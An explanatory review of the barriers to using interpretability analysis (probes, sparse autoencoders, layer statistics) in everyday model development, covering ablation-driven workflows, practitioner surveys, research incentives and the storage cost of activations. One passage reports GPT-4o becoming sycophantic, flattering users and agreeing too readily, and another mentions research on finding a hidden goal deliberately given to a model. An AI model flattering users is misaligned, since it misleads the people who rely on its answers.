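# Practical barriers to using interpretability analysis in routine neural network development

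## How networks are developed and what looking inside them involves

Interpretability analysis means examining a neural network's activations or weights to find out what the network represents or how it computes. It has long been meant partly to help developers debug and improve their models, a purpose that *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) listed beside explanation, model comparison and teaching. But developers build most networks without it, by changing something, training again and comparing scores. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers only need to design the training process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms that the network learns.

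### Layers, activations and training

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which are numbers also called parameters. The list a layer outputs for a given input is its activation. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces a list for every token. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has 16 layers and lists of 2,048 numbers. A 1,000-token document therefore yields about 33 million numbers, even if a developer records only the main output of each layer.

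The list of activations for a single input is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers usually study a layer's representation, which is the pattern of activations it uses to encode many inputs. For example, they may want to know whether a layer produces similar activations for all photographs of lions and different ones for everything else.

Training starts from random weights. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training loss is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. An algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for hundreds of thousands of steps or more. To see whether the model has learned something general, developers compute a validation score, which is the loss or accuracy on data kept out of training.

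During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given step. Checkpoints let developers resume after a crash and let anyone examine the network as it was at that step. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), Ai2 saved OLMo 2 1B at least every 1,000 steps and published 267 of the checkpoints. Most developers of large models release only the final weights or release none.

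Large language models are trained in stages. The longest, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text from an enormous and varied collection. Later stages use far less data, chosen for specific purposes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining a family of Ai2 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training them on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a stage for long documents. In post-training, the model then learns from example answers, from pairs of better and worse answers, and from rewards for correct ones. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) took about 47 days before post-training and about 9 days for post-training.

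### The development cycle

Full-size training runs are too expensive for trying out ideas, so developers use small ones. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes open models, describes this practice in unusual detail. The team started its 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3, from an architecture that others had already shown to work, and followed the rule "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps". In its main test, it trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens with only one thing changed, which took a day and a half on a machine with eight GPUs. It then compared the loss curve and a set of benchmark scores with those of the unchanged recipe. If the change helped, the team added it to the recipe and compared the next change with the updated version.

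The team ran over 100 of these experiments, which developers call ablations. Ablations and debugging together used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. The team ran so many partly because intuition about language models is poor. For example, Hugging Face notes that adding scientific papers from arXiv can make small models worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text.

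Larger projects repeat the test at several sizes. Reflection, an AI company, used a ladder of models from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters before training its Beam model, which has 23 billion parameters active for any one token. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines the score for a proposed change as its compute efficiency:

$$CE = \frac{C_{\text{ref}}(L)}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent on the changed model, $L$ is the validation loss it reached, and $C_{\text{ref}}(L)$ is the computation the unchanged recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. The team estimated $C_{\text{ref}}(L)$ from a curve fitted to the unchanged recipe's results at each size. If the unchanged recipe would have needed 10% more computation to match a changed model's loss, the changed model's $CE$ is 1.10. Reflection treated differences under 5% as noise, and accepted a change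 if it reliably raised $CE$ as model size increased, without harming training stability or benchmark results. Changes to the architecture, the data mixture and the numerical format all had to meet this standard.

The weak point in the development cycle is predicting how a large model will perform from experiments on small ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes such prediction as "ubiquitous" in language model development but not always reliable, since on some benchmarks a model performs no better than chance until it is big. Reflection found little signal in models with fewer than half a billion active parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute the unreliability to poor tuning. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings such as the learning rate at each size, they found no dependable relation between size and loss. With 256 combinations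 they found an accurate one, starting from models of 4 million parameters. The two sides disagree about how to run the cycle, but both would settle the question with scores, and neither remedy requires examining a model's activations.

Developers can improve networks without understanding them if they can rank two models and have enough computation to keep trying. SwiGLU, now a standard component, is an example. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) replaced part of a standard layer with versions in which one set of numbers multiplies, or gates, another. He kept the number of weights and the amount of computation equal. On held-out text, the SwiGLU version had a loss of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for the ordinary layer. Shazeer credited the result to "divine benevolence" and offered no explanation.

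Developers made SwiGLU the default in open language models without waiting to learn why it works better, and Beam uses it too. Six years after Shazeer's paper, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, still described the reasons for its advantage as unclear and proposed an explanation. They showed that in a simplified two-layer network, the gate makes the optimisation problem better behaved, so the training loss falls faster, while the gap between training and evaluation loss stays about the same.

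Software can now run the cycle by itself. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported on an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who let an AI agent edit the training code of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together gave an 11% speed-up in training a larger model. Karpathy remarked that a swarm of agents could optimise any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. That metric could in principle be an internal measurement (a number computed from activations or weights instead of outputs), but somebody would first have to show that improving it improves the model. Meanwhile, as trial and error takes less effort, interpretability analysis becomes harder to justify.

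Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that progress has come mostly from more data, computation and parameters. They argue that this approach is running into bottlenecks, so further gains will have to come from work on the model's internals. Beam is some evidence against such bottlenecks, since its loss followed the predicted curve across four orders of magnitude of computation.

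### Kinds of interpretability analysis

The methods differ a good deal in what a developer has to supply and in what comes back.

| Kind of analysis | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | Activations on a sample of inputs, or just the weights | A number per layer, such as the typical size of its activations or its saturation (the share of its dimensions needed to account for 99% of their variance) |
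| Probe | Activations, plus a label for each input | How accurately a simple classifier can read the label from the layer |
| Representation similarity | Activations of two layers or two networks on the same inputs | A score for how alike the two representations are |
| Dictionary of features | A very large store of activations and a second training run, usually of a sparse autoencoder (an added network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries) | A list of directions, many of them recognisable as concepts, and which of them are active on a given input |
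| Causal intervention | Code that can alter activations while the network runs, and a way to score the output | The change in behaviour when a part is removed, replaced or pushed in some direction |
| Attribution graph | Usually a dictionary of features for many layers, plus a tracing computation for each output studied | A diagram of which features influenced which others while the model produced that output |

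Layer statistics are the only kind of internal analysis already used in ordinary training. Reflection's engineers noticed unusually large activations after Beam's attention blocks (the parts that move information between tokens) and added a gate to suppress them. They were monitoring for instability, though, and such statistics show little about what a layer encodes.

Similarity scores are useful for tracking how a network changes during training. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes work by Maithra Raghu and colleagues, who compared snapshots taken during training with the finished network and found that the early layers reach their final form well before the later ones.

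To use a probe, a researcher names a concept and checks whether the layer encodes it. When using a dictionary, the researcher first splits the activations into parts and then has to work out what each part stands for. Sharkey and colleagues call this second approach reverse engineering, and divide it into decomposing the network, describing the pieces and testing the descriptions. This approach can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, but it requires much more computation and interpretation.

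### A probe, step by step

Suppose a developer has a trained image classifier and wants to know whether its fifth layer separates photographs with a lion from photographs without one. The developer runs a few thousand labelled photographs through the network, leaving its weights alone, and keeps the fifth layer's activation $h$ for each. The probe is a logistic regression on those lists:

$$p(\text{lion}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

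The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight from $w$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability. The developer fits the probe by choosing $w$ and $b$ so that the probabilities match the labels, then tests it on photographs not used for fitting. If half of those photographs contain lions and the probe is right 95% of the time, the fifth layer holds information about whether a photograph contains a lion in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Repeating this at every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth.

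Alain and Bengio did the same with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, using 1,000 categories instead of two. Probes on the raw input were right 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 12% after the third of the network's 16 blocks, 24% after the seventh, 49% after the thirteenth and 69% after the last.

Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so information about the photograph cannot increase with depth. The probe's score rises because later layers arrange the information in a form the probe can use more easily. A low score at an early layer therefore does not show that the information is missing. A high score can also mislead. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Even an accurate probe shows only that a label correlates with some pattern in the activations. Testing whether the network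 uses that pattern requires a causal intervention.

Alain and Bengio also gave an early example of a probe detecting a fault that could not be seen in the loss. They built an extremely deep network of 128 layers, with a shortcut that carried the input past the first half. The network trained and its loss looked normal, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first 64 layers. Because they had designed the network to go wrong, the example shows that such a fault can occur despite a good loss, but not how often it occurs in real projects.

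Probing moderately sized models can take little computing. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports probing 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 20 of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The main experiments took about six hours of computing on Apple hardware.

### What routine use would require

An analysis that developers run routinely, as they check a loss curve, has to meet four requirements. It has to take a reasonable amount of time and compute compared with the alternative, which at Hugging Face was another day and a half on eight GPUs. It has to be easy to run on the developer's own code, and the core of a training framework can exceed 90,000 lines, written to keep many processors busy rather than to expose activations. Its results have to be valid, meaning they reflect something real about the network and can be reproduced. Finally, it has to change what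 the developer does and lead to a better model than the same effort spent on further ablations would have produced.

The sections below first cover how often developers now use internal analysis, then these demands in roughly the order developers meet them.

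## How often developers use internal analysis, and the reasons they give for not using it

Developers seem to rarely use internal analysis when they build a model, apart from the layer statistics that warn of instability. This is partly an inference, because most of the available surveys covered what researchers read and cite, or how well explanation methods had worked for people who already used them, rather than how often ordinary developers examine activations. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, describe practitioners' views on adopting explanation methods as "underexplored".

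### Influence on ideas and on engineering

In the largest study, *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) started from every paper published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing, and built a citation graph of 185,384 papers. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

An interpretability or analysis paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from outside the subfield. Among respondents who worked on other topics, 60% said the subfield's work gave them research ideas, and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can do.

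Interpretability seems to influence model building less than it influences other areas of research. Respondents rated its importance for five areas, and engineering large language models came last. For that work, 31% called interpretability unimportant, whereas 72% called it very important for work on bias. Most thought that progress since 2019 would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than outsiders did. Of the 50 most-cited papers from other subfields, which mostly introduced datasets, models and methods, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper.

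Mosbach and colleagues also found evidence that interpretability research influences other work. They examined 456 papers from other subfields that drew heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and over a third proposed a new method. But they counted as interpretability research any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how models behave or work inside. One of their examples is a group of bias-reduction methods built on datasets that test a model's outputs for stereotypes. Using such a dataset doesn't require looking at activations, so these figures probably overstate the influence of internal analysis. The study also provides little evidence about companies, since only one survey respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research.

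### What practitioners use

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, many of them in banking, healthcare and software. They recruited through acquaintances and looked for people who had dealt with interpretability or had to explain a model's results to others, so the sample cannot show how common such experience was.

The participants in Hong and colleagues' study worked on problems such as estimating credit risk or predicting that a patient would get worse. They had to satisfy colleagues who checked or used the model, and they wanted interpretability to help with this. Hong and colleagues concluded that the work served to build trust between people in the organisation as much as trust in the model, which is a different purpose from deciding which architecture to train next.

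Use of explanation software has grown since then. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a 2026 review of empirical research, practitioners in studies since 2023 are adopting toolkits and adapting methods such as SHAP and LIME to their own needs. Both methods estimate how much each part of an input, such as a loan applicant's income, contributed to the output. They can do this by changing the input and observing the output, without access to the network's layers. Industry could therefore be using more "interpretability tools" while doing almost no more internal analysis.

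Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a similar pattern when they asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Of these, 70.6% had chosen feature attribution, the family of methods that includes SHAP and LIME. The team also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 31% of the papers as dealing with concept-based methods such as sparse autoencoders, 19% with mechanistic interpretability (work on a network's internal computations) and only 18% with feature attribution. These percentages are approximate, since the language model matched human answers 88% of the time in a check of just 25 items. Still, published research has shifted toward studying a network's internals much more than the use of explanation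 methods has.

Moshkovitz and colleagues begin by claiming that explanations rarely influence real workflows, but their respondents were more positive. Of those surveyed, 52.9% had wanted to debug a model and 76.5% found the method at least moderately helpful. However, 38.2% had trouble fitting it into their workflow. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and the team cites earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Even so, the survey provides stronger evidence that these tools are awkward to use than that they are useless.

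### What developers describe when they release a model

Technical reports are more direct evidence because developers use them to explain how they made their decisions. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Each of its blocks contains 384 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to six of them. The loss spiked repeatedly during training, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily.

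The engineers found that the spikes consistently occurred with outliers (abnormal values) in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make the outliers worse. They made two changes. The first limits the values inside SwiGLU, capping the gate at 10 and keeping the part it multiplies between −10 and 10. The second chooses experts using a slightly older copy of the weights. This adds about 20% to training time while it is on, so the system turns it on only after a spike and later returns to normal training. Both changes worked, but DeepSeek says their principles "remain insufficiently understood" and plans to monitor more internal metrics.

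DeepSeek's engineers, like Reflection's with Beam, looked inside the network because training was unstable, and they considered a fix good if the loss was stable and performance did not suffer. Any team that trains its own models can easily do this kind of monitoring, but using probes or dictionaries of features would be a much bigger step.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), who want more practical work, make a similar estimate in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They collected cases in which analysis led to useful action, including Anthropic's use of internal activations in a 2025 safety audit of its Claude model, but describe such successes as "a relatively small fraction of the broader literature".

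### The argument that developers can do without it

Among respondents to Mosbach and colleagues' survey who did not find interpretability useful in their own work, a common opinion was that good models need only scale and performance. They thought interpretability helps people understand models but not build them.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) reports a more moderate version that he often hears as an interpretability researcher, which is that at this stage of the field, gathering messy evidence takes less effort than stopping to work out a theory. This is reasonable for anyone who can run an ablation in a day and a half, but less so when experiments are expensive or a fault does not show up in the scores.

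Potts thinks that sceptics undercount the successes. He lists several improvements that came from studying networks' internals, starting with an image classifier from 2013. He also counts the informal work that engineers do when they study attention or outlier values. By that definition, DeepSeek's search for the cause of its loss spikes was interpretability work, and such work is fairly common. Counting it improves the field's record, but doesn't give developers a reason to adopt more specialised methods, such as fitting probes.

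Potts's hardest case concerns GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to Potts, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing post-training and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives). As far as the public knows, nobody traced the fault to particular weights or activations. OpenAI may have done more in private, and one incident cannot settle the matter, but ordinary methods seem to have been enough to fix a serious fault in a widely used product.

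Potts adds that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. Since he advocates for interpretability research, his view makes it seem less likely that developers forgo internal analysis out of ignorance or laziness.

### What researchers get rewarded for

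Developers might use internal analysis more if researchers gave them methods with proven benefits. Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers have little incentive to produce such methods. Reviewers can accept a paper for the novelty of its method without asking for an application, and they may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to improve scores on established benchmarks. Interpretability has no agreed equivalent, so a researcher can publish for years without learning whether a method helps anyone.

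Moshkovitz and colleagues' count of conference papers fits this diagnosis. They found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve and 11% included a study with users. A high share of new methods is normal in machine learning, but with so few papers defining goals or studying users, developers face a growing choice of methods with little evidence about which one to pick.

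Orgad and colleagues also report on a 2025 workshop at ICML, one of the three conferences in that count. For 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough. The workshop was about actionable interpretability, so the share would probably be higher in the field as a whole. But one reviewer's complaint was enough for a paper to count, and a reviewer's opinion is only a rough guide to whether anyone could use the method.

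Some researchers also have a principled reason not to help developers build better models. They see safety as the field's only proper goal and regard performance gains as a "dual use" problem, since the same insight can make AI more capable as well as safer. Recent work aimed at practical results has also mostly focused on safety. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues propose testing research on "proxy tasks", concrete problems that show whether a method works. One of their examples is finding a hidden goal that researchers have deliberately given a model. A method that succeeds at this could be valuable without helping a developer choose between two mixtures of training data.

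### Skills, teams and access

Developers who want to try internal analysis need to know a good deal about model internals and specialised software. Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023), in *From Discovery to Adoption*, studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but their difficulties were nearly identical: they struggled to formulate the problem, depended on other people during an investigation, and had no standard practices on their teams. After showing early design ideas to seven practitioners, the researchers concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching as they worked. If so, hiring one specialist or running one course will not solve the problem, because the methods and tasks keep changing.

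In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 34 respondents named 40 distinct explanation methods, 16 of them for feature attribution alone. Of these respondents, 23.5% did not know which method to choose, and 26.5% were unsure how to set its parameters. The most common complaints, at 44.1% each, were not knowing how to check an explanation's quality and having difficulty explaining the results to end users. The respondents had direct experience with such methods, and most had used one of the simpler kinds, so a training engineer trying a sparse autoencoder for the first time would presumably have more difficulty.

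The way companies organise their teams may add to the difficulty. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the work of a dedicated mechanistic interpretability team with goals drawn from AI safety. Such a team can develop expertise that a training group has no time for, but someone then has to share its findings with the training group early enough to affect the next run. This barrier is plausible and matches the coordination problems in the interviews, but there is little direct evidence that it keeps internal analysis out of training.

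Lack of access is a clearer obstacle, though it affects a different group. Most methods need a model's weights and activations, which customers don't get when they use a closed model through a company's servers. Orgad and colleagues point out that worries about the most powerful models motivate much of the field, yet those models are often closed to outside researchers.

Publishing a model's final weights, as DeepSeek did, lets outsiders examine the finished network, but they need checkpoints and training data to study how a particular training decision changed it. Ettinger and colleagues published both for Olmo 3, along with the training code and logs, so outsiders can follow a 32-billion-parameter model through every stage of its development. This is very useful for research on how training shapes representations. But lack of access cannot explain how often developers analyze models they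 train themselves, since they already have this access.

### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

Orgad and colleagues propose that researchers judge interpretability work partly by its actionability. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions whose purpose lies outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. They define an action as a decision that people would not otherwise have made.

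Actionability can be rated on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies the action. "Could inform safety research" rates low, and an exact specification with implementation details rates high. Validation is how well evidence supports the action's usefulness. A recommendation for a specific but untested change to training would be concrete but unvalidated.

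The requirement that developers would not have acted without the internal analysis is hard to meet, and outsiders often cannot check it. DeepSeek's engineers saw outliers and limited the range of values in SwiGLU. But other developers had already used such limits to stabilise training, so DeepSeek might have tried them anyway. A convincing test would need a comparison team working on the same problem without the internal analysis.

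The proposal comes with a checklist for researchers:

1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually solve.
2. Decide who would use the result.
3. State what they could do with it.
4. Carry out that action and measure its effect.
5. Test it on large models and realistic data.
6. Judge success by practical measures, including whether the method beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, works in other settings, and leaves unrelated abilities intact.

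How an interpretability method compares with baselines matters most to a developer. Orgad and colleagues criticise the habit of comparing interpretability methods only with one another, because the best of them may still be worse than a well-written prompt. They concede that practitioners need decisive evidence that a method gives better results for little extra effort, and that many lines of research lack such evidence.

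Bau (2025) raised a serious objection to judging research this way in *In Defense of Curiosity*, a workshop talk given in response to Nanda some months before the checklist appeared. Bau compares the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen had learned to make spectacles. Telescopes soon followed, and their obvious use was spotting distant ships. Galileo pointed one at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau argues that AI offers a similar chance to investigate what thinking is, and that researchers should take it even if the answers have no use.

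A reader objected that Galileo was already deeply involved in the scientific debates of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. Bau's revised position is fairly close to that of Nanda and colleagues, who accept curiosity-driven projects as long as a proxy task tests the results.

A separate argument, from a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that planning for impact steers people away from the most important discoveries, because how those will matter is nearly impossible to predict. Orgad and colleagues reply that they do not expect all work to be useful immediately, and one of their own examples supports this position. In 2021, researchers proposed that certain layers of a language model act as a memory that pairs keys with values. Their paper recommended no particular action and would have rated low on both scales, but others later used the idea to develop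 methods for editing what a model knows. A conference that rejected every such paper would lose some of the field's most useful ideas. However, this argument is about which research to support, and it does not give a developer a reason to run an analysis now.

A checklist alone is unlikely to change researchers' incentives much. Following it takes extra work, such as experiments on large models and comparisons with strong baselines, and reviewers may still prefer a new method. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer an alternative list of five points, starting with precise definitions and falsifiable claims. They add that review processes must change to reward such work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes another evaluation framework and describes the field's standards as still evolving. Researchers would be more likely to follow any of these lists if conferences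 or funders required it. Shared benchmarks such as AxBench, which includes ordinary methods for steering language models, could help more because a poor result is hard to ignore.

Better papers alone would not get the methods used. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% of respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. Practitioners in the studies covered by *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* also praised ready-made toolkits because they didn't have to write everything themselves. This evidence is only suggestive, but it suggests that good software would increase use faster than stricter publication standards. The checklist would mainly help developers by showing which methods are worth packaging.

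## Recording activations: computing, memory and storage costs

A network normally discards its activations soon after computing them. A developer who wants to analyse them has to save them, summarise them as they are produced, or recompute them later. A full record is often too big to store, but simple layer statistics take very little computation compared with another training run.

### The size of a full record

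Take a language model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 2 bytes. This is the shape of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. If a developer records only the main output of each layer, one token leaves

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 262 kilobytes. A billion tokens leave about 262 terabytes, and a billion is not many by the standards of pretraining. The 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining would leave about 1.5 million terabytes in a model of this shape.

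The total rises further if the developer records several places in each layer or stores each number at higher precision. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) did both for *Gemma Scope*, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on Google's open Gemma 2 models, recording three places per layer at 4 bytes per number. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the activations from one place in one layer took up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) for 8 billion tokens, and the project stored about 20 pebibytes in all. For its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes.

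### Keeping a running covariance matrix

Many layer statistics, including saturation, need only the layer's covariance matrix, a table showing how each pair of dimensions varies together. For the example model, this matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, regardless of the number of tokens. Stored as 64-bit numbers, it takes $4{,}096^2 \times 8$ bytes, or about 134 megabytes per layer and 4.3 gigabytes for all 32 layers.

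If $x_i$ is the activation for token $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean over $n$ tokens, the covariance matrix is

$$Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{T}$$

This form seems to require keeping every activation, because the mean is unknown until the last token. But multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, three of which combine into $-\bar{x}\bar{x}^{T}$:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i x_i^{T} - \bar{x}\bar{x}^{T}$$

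Both remaining parts can be accumulated batch by batch. *Delve* (Shenk, Richter and Byttner, 2022) describes software that does this during training. For each batch $b$, with activations $A_b$ stored as one row per token, the program adds the number of rows to $n$, the rows to a running vector total, and $A_b^{T}A_b$ to a running matrix total. It can then discard the batch. Dividing the two totals by $n$ at any point gives the mean and the average of the products, and so gives $Q$. Several machines can keep separate totals and add them together.

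The final subtraction can lose precision. If a dimension has a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 1, the program must subtract 1,000,000 from 1,000,001, and 32-bit numbers near 1,000,000 are about 0.06 apart. Delve therefore converts activations to 64-bit numbers by default. An earlier version of the algorithm, published in *Spectral Analysis of Latent Representations* (Shenk, Richter and colleagues, 2019), makes this error less likely by subtracting the running mean from each new activation before multiplying.

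Training also changes the weights at every step, so running totals kept for too long mix activations from many versions of the network. The developer has to reset the totals regularly so that they describe the current version.

For a layer of width $d$, computing $A_b^{T}A_b$ takes about $2d^2$ operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each entry of the matrix. A standard transformer layer has about $12d^2$ weights. Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, 2 to compute the output and 4 to work out how the weights should change, which comes to $72d^2$. The share is therefore

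$$\frac{2d^2}{72d^2} \approx 2.8\%$$

if the program uses every token in every layer. With one token in a hundred, it falls below 0.03%.

The estimate leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which adds to the total for training on long documents and makes the covariance's share smaller. It also assumes that the GPU does both calculations equally fast, but an Nvidia H100 multiplies 64-bit matrices at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. Measuring every token in 64-bit would therefore take around 40% as much GPU time as training, instead of 3%. Sampling tokens avoids most of this time, as does multiplying each batch in 32-bit numbers and keeping only the running totals in 64-bit, though the second method is less precise.

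### How many tokens are enough

A covariance matrix computed from too few tokens is misleading, because $n$ tokens can show variance in at most $n-1$ directions. A developer who uses 1,000 tokens on a layer 4,096 wide will never measure a saturation above about 24%, even if the layer's activations vary in all 4,096 directions.

Using only as many tokens as a layer has dimensions can still underestimate its saturation. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and its variance is equal in all directions, so its true saturation is 99%. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, implies that 4,096 independent tokens would give a saturation of about 77%, because some directions look more variable than others by chance. Ten times as many tokens would give about 98%. The error is usually smaller in real layers, which concentrate their variance in fewer directions. However, neighbouring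 tokens in a document are not independent, so the sample should come from many documents. A simple check is to keep adding tokens until the measurement stops changing.

Forty thousand tokens is a tiny sample compared with the millions that a single training step for a large language model often covers. But a sample big enough to estimate a covariance matrix can miss rare inputs, which are often the ones a developer wants to look at.

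Mehta, Portillo and colleagues (2020) observed in *Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis* that ten training experiments with VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on 60,000 small images would produce 350 gigabytes of activations. They therefore chose a small set of images and stored activations only for those.

Their best method used the network's last hidden layer, which produced just 84 numbers per image in a handwritten-digit classifier. They fitted a simple classifier to those numbers, ranked the images by how clearly each belonged to its class, and took most of the sample from the more ambiguous images. A random 5% sample of the digits contained one misclassified image, while theirs contained 85 of the 107 misclassified images in the full test set.

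Random samples were adequate for estimating neurons' average activations but poor for finding which neurons responded most strongly. Mehta and colleagues' 5% sample identified the 100 most active neurons with a precision of 0.98 on the digits but only 0.70 on photographs of galaxies. The galaxy sample had 105 images, and precision rose to about 0.85 with 500 images. The method also requires running every image through the network once, so it saves much more storage than computation.

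Later work on language models took the simpler approach of storing fewer activations and reusing them. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, studied how many different activations are needed to train a sparse autoencoder when each can be used repeatedly. They used one layer of Llama-3.1 8B and a training budget of 1.28 billion activations. For a dictionary of about 16,000 entries, using 20 million activations 64 times each worked nearly as well as using 1.28 billion different ones. The share of variance that the autoencoder reproduced was within 0.005 of the best result, and storage fell from 9.54 tebibytes to 152.6 gibibytes. A dictionary eight times larger needed 160 million activations, which reduced the storage saving to eightfold.

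These results come from single training runs, and the share of variance reproduced says little about rare concepts. Koriagin and colleagues give the chance that a sample of $U$ independent activations misses a feature occurring with probability $p$:

$$(1-p)^U$$

A sample of 20 million tokens has an 82% chance of missing a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens, and replaying the same sample cannot recover it. Storing the smaller sample therefore works well for studying common features but poorly for finding unusual failures.

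### Storing, streaming and recomputing

The main options for the example model differ greatly in size and in what the developer can do later.

| Option | Space needed for a billion tokens | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Store every activation | 262 terabytes | Little information, but reading the data back can be slow |
| Keep running covariances | 4.3 gigabytes | Any link between an activation and its input |
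| Store a sample of 50,000 tokens | 13 gigabytes | Most rare inputs |
| Stream activations to another program | A temporary buffer | The chance to look again |
| Recompute on demand | The text and a 13-gigabyte checkpoint | GPU time for every new question |

Storing activations makes sense when a developer will use them many times. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expected to reuse theirs often because they wanted to retrain their autoencoders with different settings. They note that generating activations as needed would be better if the settings were known in advance or fast disks were unavailable. Reading the stored activations fast enough was still a problem, since training one autoencoder at full speed required more than a gibibyte per second. They built shared servers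 so that several training jobs could use each read.

Engineers who make language models faster must also choose between storing activations and recomputing them. They train a small draft model to guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. Recent draft models learn from the large model's activations. *SpecZip* (Kim, Kil and colleagues, 2026) reports that recomputing these activations at every training step takes two to three times as much GPU time as storing them. But a standard training set produces 34 to 55 terabytes of activations, too much for the local disk of an eight-GPU machine.

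Their solution is to compress the activations by storing the directions with the most variance more precisely and dropping those with the least. In a 4-billion-parameter model, 99% of the variance across five recorded layers lay in 32% of the directions. The compressed data took up 2.2 to 3.4 terabytes. Draft models trained on it performed 99–101% as well as those trained on the full data for one design, and about 97% as well for another.

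This kind of compression is riskier for interpretability than it appears from those scores. At this setting it discarded 58% of the directions in the 4-billion-parameter model, and a direction with little variance may still carry the information a probe is meant to detect. Saving only the active entries of an existing dictionary also loses whatever the dictionary fails to capture, but it takes up little space. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports about 12 gigabytes per layer for 24 million tokens.

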